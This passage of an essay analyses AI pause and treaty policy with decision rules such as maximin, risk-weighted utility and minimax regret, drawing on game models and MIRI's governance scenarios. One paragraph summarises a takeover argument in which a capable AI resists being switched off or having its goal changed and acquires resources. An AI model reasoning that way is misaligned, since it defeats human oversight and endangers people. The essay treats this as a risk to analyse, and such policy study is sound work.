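We can learn little about timing from either game. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up ideas developed at the frontier. At first, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of its progress.

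If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. With a steady pace of own research, it would catch up after

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. Gan's figures for these, about 0.106 and 4.4, would give nearly 16 months. The follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows, which brings the catch-up time down to 12 months, still twice the original lead.

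The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country before one of them develops AI that outperforms the top human experts in every field. Safety research continues during the pauses.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

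A leader acting alone gets nearly all the benefit of a joint 12-month pause, but it can't pause for longer without losing its lead.

Some domestic rules raise the global risk of catastrophe. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent if a follower is racing. A rule that researchers may use only models several months old, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI to 68 per cent and raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up while doing less safety research. Devoting a fixed 5 per cent of computing power to making AI more capable and 25 per cent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and cuts the global risk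 to 41 per cent.

These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the loser's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance. Much of the case for pausing alone therefore depends on what the winner could do about a rival's unsafe AI.

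Sharing safety research would help in that case. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns, the 94 per cent falls to 47. Rendall and colleagues recommend this sharing and cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How long could an agreement last?

A joint pause leaves each country tempted to advance in secret. In Gan's main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race. If *q* is the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay when

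3.2 − 2.2*q* ≤ 2.5,

so inspectors need about a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme before it draws level.

Detecting cheating in time gets harder every month. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that started cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to catch up, but one that started at month 24 would need only 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, enough monitoring would cost more than that gain after month 18.9, so the countries would rather race.

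| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and made all its progress through its own research, it could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement would never hold at the original monitoring cost.

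Gan's inputs are scenario judgments. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the same AI Futures Project example as the 75 per cent risk, and Gan chose the value of each outcome to the two governments for illustration. The dates are very sensitive to those choices. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent in a race and 10 per cent under cooperation. If governments instead used the model's own risks for the 36-month pause, 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent under cooperation, cooperation would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, and its threat to restart would not deter the follower.

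### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares wider political arrangements. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. In their preferred scenario, states first build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere, and then use it to halt frontier development, possibly for decades. In another, the US government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide. In a third, called "light touch", lightly regulated companies keep competing as they do today. In a fourth, called "threat of sabotage", great powers hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects.

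| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship. The halt gets a medium rating because someone could abuse the off switch. Barnett and Scher think a treaty that binds every party equally carries less of this danger than American control, though. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they reject both scenarios in which companies or governments race towards it. Threats of sabotage might slow the race, but only while each side can see and reach the other's projects.

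Someone who judged each scenario by its worst rating would also choose the halt, since all the other rows contain a "high". But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they apply only to a halt that works. An attempted halt might fail and leave the world with a race or with threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI.

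They also think a halt in the United States alone would be unstable, because other countries would eventually catch up. It could still allow time for negotiation and show other governments that Washington was serious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later drafted a treaty that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

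### Is "someone else will build it" self-fulfilling?

The expectation that a rival will build can be self-fulfilling, and worst-case reasoning makes this more likely. Suppose two governments both use the four-column table for a single actor. Under maximin, building and forgoing AI tie for each government, and each breaks the tie by considering its regrets or the prize for winning. Both build, so each turns out to have been right about the other. If each had been confident that the other would abstain, both would have forgone AI under the same rule.

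The moratorium game has the same structure if the states use maximin instead of expected utility. If both are careful, the worst outcome for either is a safe defeat. Racing could bring catastrophe, so a state that thinks defeat is less bad should stay careful as long as its rival does. Once one state races, catastrophe is possible whatever the other does, and maximin no longer gives the other a reason for restraint. States that use maximin are therefore always in the situation called Trust, where each state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

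Even if the belief that rivals are racing is self-fulfilling, a government gains nothing by giving it up if they are already racing. Whether China is racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Critics of a moratorium, cited by Roussel and colleagues, point to Alibaba's announced roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of its government's intentions, but a rival company can also build dangerous AI.

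Saying that a rival will build it "anyway" also overlooks how much rivals depend on the leader. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability. If that is even roughly right, the progress a leader expects from its rival is partly a result of the leader's own work. Stopping could therefore delay the rival's AI a good deal, though it might not prevent it. This argument is much weaker for a company in the middle of the pack, because its competitors can copy the leaders instead.

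The usual solution is verification, which lets each side see that the other has stopped. Gan's governments would keep an agreement if there were a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A maximin government, which considers only the worst case, would find even 99 per cent insufficient, because inspectors might still have missed a secret programme. Inspections could change its verdict only if they made such a programme too implausible to count as a credible threat.

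## How unlikely can a worst case be and still decide the matter?

Maximin sets no minimum probability for the worst case, which was Harsanyi's complaint about it. Even if the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a trillion, maximin requires Forgo.

Some people reason this way about their own lives. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses experiments from 1998 and 2009 that offered people a reward for swallowing one pill from a stack containing a deadly one. Some refused however large the stack was. Expected utility theory can't explain that, because it implies that the deal is worth taking if the chance of death is small enough. But these people presumably cross roads despite the risk, so they may have refused because they disliked the offer rather than because they always decide by the worst case.

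Maximin is appealing partly because it seems to avoid the trouble expected value has with tiny probabilities. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) describes the standard example, Pascal's mugging. A mugger promises you an astronomical amount of value in return for your wallet. You don't believe him, but you can't put the chance that he's telling the truth at exactly zero, so if he promises enough, handing it over has the higher expected value.

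If you follow maximin, you keep the wallet, since the mugger's promise doesn't change the worst case. But if he threatens to destroy the world unless you pay, and you admit this as a possibility, maximin requires you to pay. The only exception is if you also admit that he might destroy it after taking your money, in which case the two options tie.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves a version of this result for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and the mathematics is the same with states in place of theories. The paper calls a rule "Pascalian" if it is always possible to change the decision by adding new theories, however little credence they have. Expected value and maximin are both Pascalian. In the paper's example, a robot has to enter one of two rooms. On the theory it finds 99 per cent likely, the left room is slightly better, but on a theory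 it finds 1 per cent likely, both rooms are terrible and the left is ten times worse. Under maximin, the robot enters the right room. If the right room were instead very good on the unlikely theory, maximin would ignore that theory and the robot would enter the left room.

Under maximin, a very unlikely bad outcome can change the verdict but a very unlikely good one can't, so the dispute is over which bad outcomes to count. If AI takeover is the only one counted, maximin recommends Forgo. If an equally bad collapse without AI is also counted, the options tie. This holds even if each outcome has a one-in-a-trillion chance and would hardly affect an expected-value comparison.

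### Remote doom and remote utopia

REU does use probabilities, but it weights unlikely disasters and unlikely triumphs very differently. A worst outcome with a small probability *q* gets a weight of 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, or roughly *kq*, while a best outcome with the same probability gets *q*ᵏ.

| Rule | Weight of a one-in-a-million worst outcome | Weight of a one-in-a-million best outcome |
|---|---|---|
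| Expected utility | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| REU, *k* = 2 | 2 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| REU, *k* = 3 | 3 in a million | 1 in a million trillion |

Suppose a project will almost certainly leave the world 60 points better off than forgoing it would, but has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Under expected utility, the project is ruled out only if the disaster is about 60 million points worse than forgoing it. At *k* = 2, 30 million is enough. Now suppose a project will almost certainly leave the world one point worse off than forgoing it would, but has a one-in-a-million chance of utopia. Under expected utility, the project is acceptable if the utopia is about a million points better than forgoing it. At *k* = 2, the utopia has to be a trillion points better.

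At these probabilities, risk aversion reduces the weight of unlikely good outcomes far more than it increases the weight of unlikely bad ones. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in a million would need a *k* of about 916,000 before forgoing AI ranked higher under REU in the first payoff table. REU weighs much more heavily against building AI when someone expects it to do modest harm but wants to build it for a tiny chance of paradise.

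Risk weighting offers less protection against a small change in a probability that is already substantial. If the chance of a good future is 50 per cent, raising it by one in a billion is worth as much at *k* = 2 as under expected utility, because the slope of *p*² at one half is exactly 1. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation by Bostrom to which this applies. He assigns a 1 per cent chance of being correct to an estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point then adds about 10³⁰ lives in expectation. If humanity otherwise has an even chance of survival, REU with *k* = 2 reduces the figure to about 10²⁸, which would still outweigh the interests of everyone now alive.

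Beckstead and Thomas (2020) give the general reason in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. REU values a chance at a prize by multiplying the prize's utility by a positive number. The risk function can make that number very small, but if utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize always makes up for it.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" illustrates the problem with a devil who visits your deathbed. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life, and he offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. If utility is proportional to years of life, someone who raises probabilities to the power *k* = 2 takes every swap, because each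 one multiplies the ticket's value by about 9.98. Only someone with a *k* above about 2,300 would refuse, and a person that cautious could hardly accept any ordinary risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a negative version too, in which someone prefers 1,000 years of suffering for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for vastly longer. REU is slightly more prone to this preference than expected utility, because it multiplies the weight of the remote disaster by *k*.

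Limiting utility prevents both problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, a one-in-a-million disaster can lower an option's REU by at most 0.0002 points at *k* = 2. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a limit could make lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty seem trivial merely because things had gone very well in other galaxies, leaving the universe close to its maximum value.

### Can a scenario be partly on the list?

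Maximin and minimax regret normally treat each state of the world as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, think this is too rigid and instead give each state a degree of membership, *μ*, between 0 and 1. These degrees aren't probabilities and needn't add up to one, so someone can take collapse more seriously without taking AI takeover any less seriously.

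Dominitz and Manski think a reasonable decision rule should meet three conditions:

- If one option does at least as well as another in every state with some membership, and better in at least one, the rule doesn't rank it lower.
- States with zero membership make no difference.
- If the rule picks an option that would be best in a certain state, giving that state more membership doesn't make the rule switch to an option that would be worse there.

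They then multiply each outcome by the membership of its state and apply the familiar rules. Adding up the weighted values meets all three conditions. With a finite list, this amounts to expected utility with the memberships rescaled to sum to one.

Weighted maximin often fails because multiplying a positive number by a small weight makes it look worse. Forgoing AI is worth 40 in both states of the first table. If we add an alien invasion that everybody agrees is impossible, and so give it a membership of zero, forgoing is worth 40 × 0 = 0 in its worst state. That is the same as building, so an impossible scenario makes the verdict a tie.

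The third condition can also fail. If we add ten points to every outcome in the first table, which changes nothing under the ordinary rules, building is worth 110 if AI is safe and 10 if it is deadly, and forgoing is worth 50 either way. We also give the deadly state full membership.

| Membership of "AI is safe" | Build, lowest weighted value | Forgo, lowest weighted value | Weighted maximin picks |
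|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Build |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | Forgo |

Taking the safe state more seriously turns the rule against building, which is absurd. (Dominitz and Manski's own example of this failure assumes that all values are negative. The reversal can't actually happen there, but it can with positive values.)

A defender of maximin could therefore count every outcome as a loss from some ideal. If the ideal is 100 on the original scale and the safe state has full membership, weighted maximin picks Forgo once the membership of the deadly state exceeds 0.6. That threshold seems sensible, but it rises to 0.8 if the ideal is 200, and nothing in the problem determines which ideal to use.

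Weighted minimax regret meets all three conditions and avoids this difficulty, since regret is a difference between outcomes and doesn't depend on where the scale starts. It also limits the effect of the collapse scenario. Suppose forgoing AI is worth 60, and both the safe and deadly states have full membership. Building then has a maximum regret of 60. Forgoing has a regret of 40 if AI is safe, or 100*μ* in a collapse that AI would have prevented. Listing the collapse was enough to change the verdict of ordinary minimax regret from Forgo to Build, but the weighted verdict changes only if the collapse's membership, *μ*, exceeds 0.6.

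But it is unclear what a membership of 0.6 means. Dominitz and Manski say that choosing the number is subjective, and they plan to find out whether real decision-makers can do it. If one adviser says 0.5 and another says 0.7, they can't use a bet or a frequency to settle the disagreement. People adopt minimax regret partly because they can't defend a probability, and it isn't obvious that they could defend a membership any better.

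### Dangers nobody has listed

Some dangers may be missing from the list because nobody has thought of them. Dominitz and Manski represent these with a leftover state, which the economist Mark Machina described as "none of the above". By definition, nobody knows what each option would be worth in this state, so they suggest setting limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another.

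The precautionary principle then becomes an assumption about those limits. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who consider a choice between a well-understood option and one whose consequences depend on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will overrate the second option. In the leftover state, the well-understood option is at least as good as the other and may be far better.

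In the first table, the largest regret is 40 for building and 60 for forgoing. The leftover state changes minimax regret's verdict to Forgo only if its membership, multiplied by the most that forgoing could gain there, exceeds 60. A surprise that killed everyone would not be enough, because forgoing would be only 40 points better. If forgoing is still worth 40, building would have to turn out worse than −20 with full membership, or worse than −80 with a membership of one half. Under this rule, unknown dangers add little to the case against building unless they could be considerably worse than extinction, which is already in the table.

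The verdict also depends heavily on the assumption that the surprises fall on one side. If either option could turn out up to 100 points better than the other in the leftover state, minimax regret still picks Build while the state's membership is below 0.6, and the options tie above that. There is some reason to expect more surprises from superintelligence than from a world much like the present one, but a civilisation that gives up a major technology for ever would also be doing something new.

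### Do takeover and collapse pass the same test?

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, argues that the structure of an argument matters more when specific knowledge is scarce. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's later *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011) sets out a five-step procedure for assessing arguments that rest on a mere possibility. The steps include looking for possibilities that point the other way, checking whether science refutes any of them, and applying two symmetry tests. These tests check, roughly, whether the same action might just as easily have the opposite effect, and whether the alternative might be just as disastrous. AI takeover and collapse without AI cancel out as bare possibilities, so any difference between them has to come from the evidence.

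The most lenient test would count every possibility that nobody knows to be false. Baker discusses a theory on which people may ignore possibilities they know to be false, even if they assign them some tiny probability. This lets you ignore the mugger, since you know he is lying, but not AI takeover or collapse. Both therefore count, and maximin produces a tie.

A stricter test is whether the worst case has a realistic mechanism. Druzin and colleagues give one for takeover. They argue that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing that goal, and to acquire more intelligence and resources. It could kill people who were in the way without wanting to harm them. Critics can examine each step of this account, although the Chamber of Progress dismissed such dangers as "speculative fiction" when it opposed a Californian safety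 bill.

Engineered pandemics and nuclear war also have mechanisms, and more familiar ones, but maximin requires a mechanism that leads to an outcome as bad as extinction. The same standard should apply to AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that losing control of a system that keeps treating people well would not be catastrophic, so an argument that people will lose control meets only part of that standard.

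A scenario in which AI rescues the world must explain both what would cause the collapse and how AI would prevent it. Minimax regret requires the second explanation because there is no regret in forgoing a technology that would not have helped. Under maximin, only the worst outcome of forgoing AI matters, so the scenario needs to explain only the collapse.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, although they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They cite the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who includes AI takeover among the dangers to consider because of that statement can hardly exclude the other two. But the statement doesn't say that either of them would destroy a world without AI.

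Courts have also had to decide when a risk is too speculative to act on. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law of the European Union's Court of First Instance, the court held that regulators don't need conclusive evidence of a risk but can't act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first assess how probable the harm is. In Times Higher Education's account of the ruling, the concept of risk implies some probability of harm. On that approach, even a decision rule that uses no probabilities needs them to determine which outcomes to consider.

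The obvious way to use probabilities is to set a floor and disregard any scenario less likely than that. But someone could get around a simple floor by dividing a 2 per cent danger into thousands of precise variants that each fall below it. Beckstead and Thomas suggest looking instead at the total chance of an outcome at least that bad. This solves the problem of division, but a small change in probability can still reverse the verdict. With a floor of 1 per cent, maximin forbids building at a risk of 1.1 per cent, but at 0.9 per cent the danger doesn't count at all. Baker mentions a related objection, that treating small chances as zero makes a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom look like a free penny.

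A probability floor also requires people to know whether a scenario falls above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this objection to proposals for protecting any AI system with a significant chance of being sentient. Nobody can confidently apply such a proposal to a system without being confident which side of the threshold it is on. Estimates of the risk of AI takeover vary so widely that they raise the same problem.

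Even someone with settled estimates can get any verdict from maximin by changing how probable an outcome must be to count. Suppose they put the chance of a deadly takeover at 5 per cent and the chance of an equally bad collapse without AI at 0.5 per cent.

| Floor | Takeover | Collapse | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Left out | Left out | Build |
| 1% | Admitted | Left out | Forgo |
| 0.1% | Admitted | Admitted | Tie |

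On these estimates, expected utility and REU with *k* = 2 both favour building. Maximin favours forgoing only if the floor is set between the two risks, and a person would need a reason for setting it there other than liking the result.

Whether a worst case meets a probability floor also depends on the period considered. A collapse with a 0.01 per cent chance each year has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening within 50 years and nearly a 10 per cent chance within 1,000, so it is below a 1 per cent floor over the shorter period and well above it over the longer one. Since forgoing means never building advanced AI, the longer period seems fairer, and collapse is then hard to exclude unless the yearly danger would fall over time.

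## Why can minimax regret change its verdict when an option is added?

Someone who has settled which scenarios are credible still has to decide which options to compare. Under minimax regret, that choice can change the verdict, because a new option can raise the best outcome available in a scenario, and the regret of the old options is measured against that outcome.

Suppose we add a coordinated pause to the first payoff table, in which governments stop frontier development everywhere and run a crash programme of safety research. If AI would have been deadly, the programme finds the problem in time and the pause is worth 80. If AI would have been safe, the pause is worth 30. The figures in brackets are regrets.

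| | AI is safe | AI is deadly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 (0) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| Forgo | 40 (60) | 40 (40) | 60 |
| Pause | 30 (70) | 80 (0) | 70 |

When Build and Forgo were the only options, their largest regrets were 40 and 60 respectively, so the rule picked Build. Once the pause is added, it picks Forgo, even though it doesn't pick the pause itself and the values of building and forgoing haven't changed. If a panel of experts then reports that the pause is infeasible, the verdict goes back to Build.

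The verdict changes because adding a pause raises the best alternative in the deadly column from 40 to 80. Building a deadly AI therefore falls 80 points short of the best alternative instead of 40.

A pause has this effect if it is worth more than 60 in the deadly state and less than 40 in the safe one. If it were worth more than 40 in the safe state, it would be better than forgoing AI in either state, and the rule would pick the pause. A value of 30 is hard to justify for a short pause, because people who waited a few years for safe AI would surely be better off than people who never got it. It makes more sense for a long and expensive pause, in which researchers spent decades looking for a fault that wasn't there.

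The verdicts look stranger still when someone compares the options two at a time.

| Options on the list | Largest regrets | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| Build and Forgo | 40 and 60 | Build |
| Build and Pause | 80 and 70 | Pause |
| Forgo and Pause | 40 and 10 | Pause |
| All three | 80, 60 and 70 | Forgo |

Forgoing AI loses to each of the other two options when compared with it alone, but wins when all three are available. A parliament that applied minimax regret to one pair at a time would always end up with the pause, while one that considered all three options at once would choose to forgo AI. No single ranking of the options fits all four rows. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example, in which removing one of four actions breaks a tie between two others, and notes that maximin never causes this problem.

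Adding the pause doesn't change the ranking of building and forgoing under expected utility or REU either. If AI has an even chance of being safe, the pause has an expected utility of 55, against 50 for building and 40 for forgoing. Under REU with *k* = 2, the figures are 42.5 for the pause, 25 for building and 40 for forgoing. The verdict under both rules switches to the pause when it becomes available.

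### Which options belong on the list?

Amodei calls a pause infeasible, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible. Under minimax regret, this dispute about feasibility matters even to someone who would never choose a pause, whereas normally it would matter only to people who might choose one.

Adding an all-out race as an option can change the verdict back. Suppose the race is worth 130 if AI is safe, because the benefits arrive much sooner, and −10 if AI is deadly, because a war comes before extinction. The next table gives the largest regret of each option.

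| Options on the list | Build | Forgo | Pause | Race | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and Forgo | 40 | 60 | | | Build |
| Pause added | 80 | 60 | 70 | | Forgo |
| Race added as well | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | Build |

The verdict changes twice, and both times the option that changed it goes unchosen.

Governments can attempt a pause even if it will probably fail, so the attempt should stay on the list of options, with doubts about its success represented as states. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 30 if AI is safe and 0 if it is deadly, because somebody builds it in secret. The largest regrets are still 80, 60 and 70, since a single credible state in which the pause would have held gives building a regret of 80. Someone who expects the pause to fail therefore gets the same verdict as someone who is certain it would hold. To restore Build, the person who expects failure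 would have to show that success isn't a credible possibility.

Keeping Forgo as an option after removing the pause also needs a defence. A permanent ban must last longer than a pause, so whatever makes a pause impossible would usually make forgoing AI impossible too, leaving Build as the only option. The main exception is a pause that fails because of its own safety research. That research might need powerful chips, which a laboratory could secretly use to build advanced AI, whereas a permanent ban could close the factories that make them.

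The pause on the list should also be one that governments could bring about. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but warns that the drawbacks of the available forms of restraint may turn out to outweigh their benefits. If the 80 describes an ideal pause and the best achievable one is worth 50 in the deadly state, the largest regret from building is only 50, and the rule picks Build.

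An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why I think pause is impossible*, uses minimax regret to argue against pausing. A country that pauses can never rule out that its rival is secretly continuing development, because covert work can look just like safety research or narrow AI. If the rival wins, the country that paused loses an enormous amount. The essay treats the possible regret from cheating as much smaller, so minimax regret favors cheating.

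A commenter replied that the only winner might be the AI, in which case the cheat loses too. The objection is serious because the essay's model assumes that winning is worth having. If winning might mean extinction, cheating could forfeit everything an honest pause would have preserved, so its largest regret is no longer small. The essayist conceded that the prize would then be a lottery, but still thought that pausing would favour the most reckless cheats. The essay ends by tentatively suggesting that American and Chinese firms develop AI together. If that is possible, it belongs in the regret calculation as another option, and adding it could change how pausing and cheating rank.

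Governments have some control over which options are available. The model by Roussel and colleagues implies, for example, that sharing the gains from AI could make a mutual pause possible where it wasn't before. Someone who wants minimax regret to favour forgoing AI therefore has a reason to make a pause credible even if nobody will ever choose it, while those who want the rule to favour building have a reason to keep a pause impossible.

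The same difficulty arises in narrower decisions. Gan (2026) uses minimax regret in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to choose how a laboratory should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator must commit to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan measures regret against the fixed shares that a fully informed regulator would pick from the same list of options, and finds that committing early causes little regret unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

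That result concerns only the rules on the list. Gan also finds that safety research should get more computing power relative to customers early on and less later, which fixed shares don't allow. Adding rules that change over time could raise the benchmark and so increase the regret of every fixed rule. Whether safety research advances capability also affects which allocations are available, so a regulator who doesn't know whether it will can't be sure what the options are.

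### Build now, build later or never build

A public debate about whether to build superintelligence or ban it for ever leaves out the option of delay. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares three futures: superintelligence in 2034, superintelligence in 2100, and no superintelligence at all. The post assumes a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence goes well in 2034, as a concession to optimists, and a 70 per cent chance in 2100, because safety research would have had more time.

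To apply minimax regret, we can consider three cases, in which AI is safe at either date, safe only if people wait, or deadly at either date. Suppose a successful delay is worth 90.

| | Safe at either date | Safe only in 2100 | Deadly at either date | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in 2034 | 100 (0) | 0 (90) | 0 (40) | 90 |
| Build in 2100 | 90 (10) | 90 (0) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Never build | 40 (60) | 40 (50) | 40 (0) | 60 |

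If the only options are building in 2034 and never building, their largest regrets are 40 and 60, so minimax regret favours building. When delay is added as an option, it ranks first and building in 2034 ranks last. Delay continues to rank first as long as a successful delay is worth more than 50.

This change of verdict is much less troubling than the switch to Forgo, because the rule picks the new option. Expected utility also ranks that option first. If the 70 per cent consists of the original 50 plus 20 for AI that only a delay would make safe, building in 2100 is worth 63, compared with 50 for building in 2034 and 40 for never building. REU with *k* = 2 also ranks delay first, narrowly ahead of never building (44 against 40), while maximin still ranks never building first.

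### The mistakes a government could make about a treaty

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what heads of government would need to understand before deciding on the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. It lists the consequences of a mistake in each direction.

| Decision | What a mistake could cost | How to reverse the decision |
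|---|---|---|
| Refuse and keep developing AI | Human extinction | Sign later |
| Sign and halt | Economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and ground lost to countries that stay outside the treaty or break it | Withdraw and start again |

These are the regrets from a two-option table, without the numbers. The first row looks far worse, but extinction counts as regret for refusing only if signing would have prevented it, which it might not if other countries carried on. Both decisions are formally reversible, though a refusal could not be reversed after an extinction.

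Barrett and colleagues also list possibilities that this framing of the decision leaves out. Countries could act alone or sign the treaty later, developers could adopt other training methods that might produce safer systems, and less advanced AI could cause catastrophes. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much more fully that the danger is real than that the treaty is urgent or the best remedy.

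The omitted options could change the verdict. Suppose a different training method would give a result worth 70 where present methods would be deadly. The largest regret from refusing the treaty and carrying on as before would rise from 40 to 70, while the largest regret from signing would stay at 60. Minimax regret would then rank signing above carrying on, even if the new method had drawbacks that kept anyone from choosing it.

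### Is this a defect in the rule?

*Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) quotes an objection to minimax regret that the statistician Herman Chernoff made in 1954. Minimax regret may select one of four strategies, then switch to another when a strategy it did not select becomes unavailable. Chernoff felt that an undesirable strategy "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

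The pause is the best option if AI is deadly, so "undesirable" isn't quite the right word for it. An option that is best in no state can't change the regret of the other options. For example, adding a bungled pause worth 30 in the safe state and 20 in the deadly one would leave the regrets of building and forgoing at 40 and 60. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because the shop displays a clearly worse version next to it.

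The rule that *Maximin Safety* proposes can also change its verdict when an option is added, because it measures how far each option rises above the worst one available. In the original table, building and forgoing AI tie under this rule, since each is the worst option in one state. Adding the bungled pause breaks the tie in favor of forgoing, because forgoing is no longer the worst option in either state.

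Defenders of minimax regret usually argue that how bad a mistake is depends partly on what other options were available. Losing a patient in surgery is a worse mistake if a safe drug would have cured them. Likewise, building a deadly AI seems a worse mistake if the world could have paused and fixed it than if the only alternative was to give up AI for ever.

This explains why the regret of building rises from 40 to 80, but it doesn't justify the switch to Forgo. The pause would also have been 40 points better than forgoing AI in the deadly state, so it adds the same 40 points to the regret of both options there. The difference between building and forgoing is unchanged in every state. The ranking changes only because the rule uses only each option's largest regret, and for forgoing that is still the 60 in the safe state. Averaging the regrets with fixed probabilities would raise both averages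 equally and leave their order unchanged. This is why average regret always gives the same ranking as expected utility.

Manski replies to Chernoff that consistency across hypothetical lists of options has no value in itself. A farmer deciding between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good profit from those options, and has no reason to care what he would have done with a different set. Chernoff never argued that people who follow minimax regret end up worse off. Manski's reply seems good when the farmer knows which crops he can plant, but it helps much less with AI, because people disagree about which options are actually available.

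Dominitz and Manski take the list of options as given and treat intelligence as mainly a matter of which states someone considers. They mention research on "consideration sets", the shorter lists people use when they can't evaluate everything. In their view, ignoring an option counts against someone's intelligence only if they could have recognised and evaluated it without effort or expense. By that standard, a government that leaves a verified pause off its list may be acting sensibly, since it is difficult to work out whether inspectors could enforce one. But under minimax regret, the omission could still determine whether the government builds.

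Manski argues for minimax regret on practical grounds. Conventional statistical tests usually allow a 5 per cent chance of one kind of error and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of the other, however much harm each would do. He explains that regret accounts for both the probability and the size of an error, and treats errors in either direction alike. He and two colleagues have applied the rule to climate policy, where dozens of models disagree and nobody can show which is best. A planner can look for a policy that wouldn't do much worse than the best one under any credible model, without having to pick a model.

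Yet he thinks a person can rationally choose any option that no other option dominates, which includes all three options in the table with the pause. So even the rule's best-known living defender gives no reason to think that someone who disagrees with its verdict on AI is making a mistake.

### What the axioms require

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by their axioms, the general principles that each rule satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate and extend Milnor's results. Their axioms include these three:

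- An option that is strictly better in every state ranks higher.
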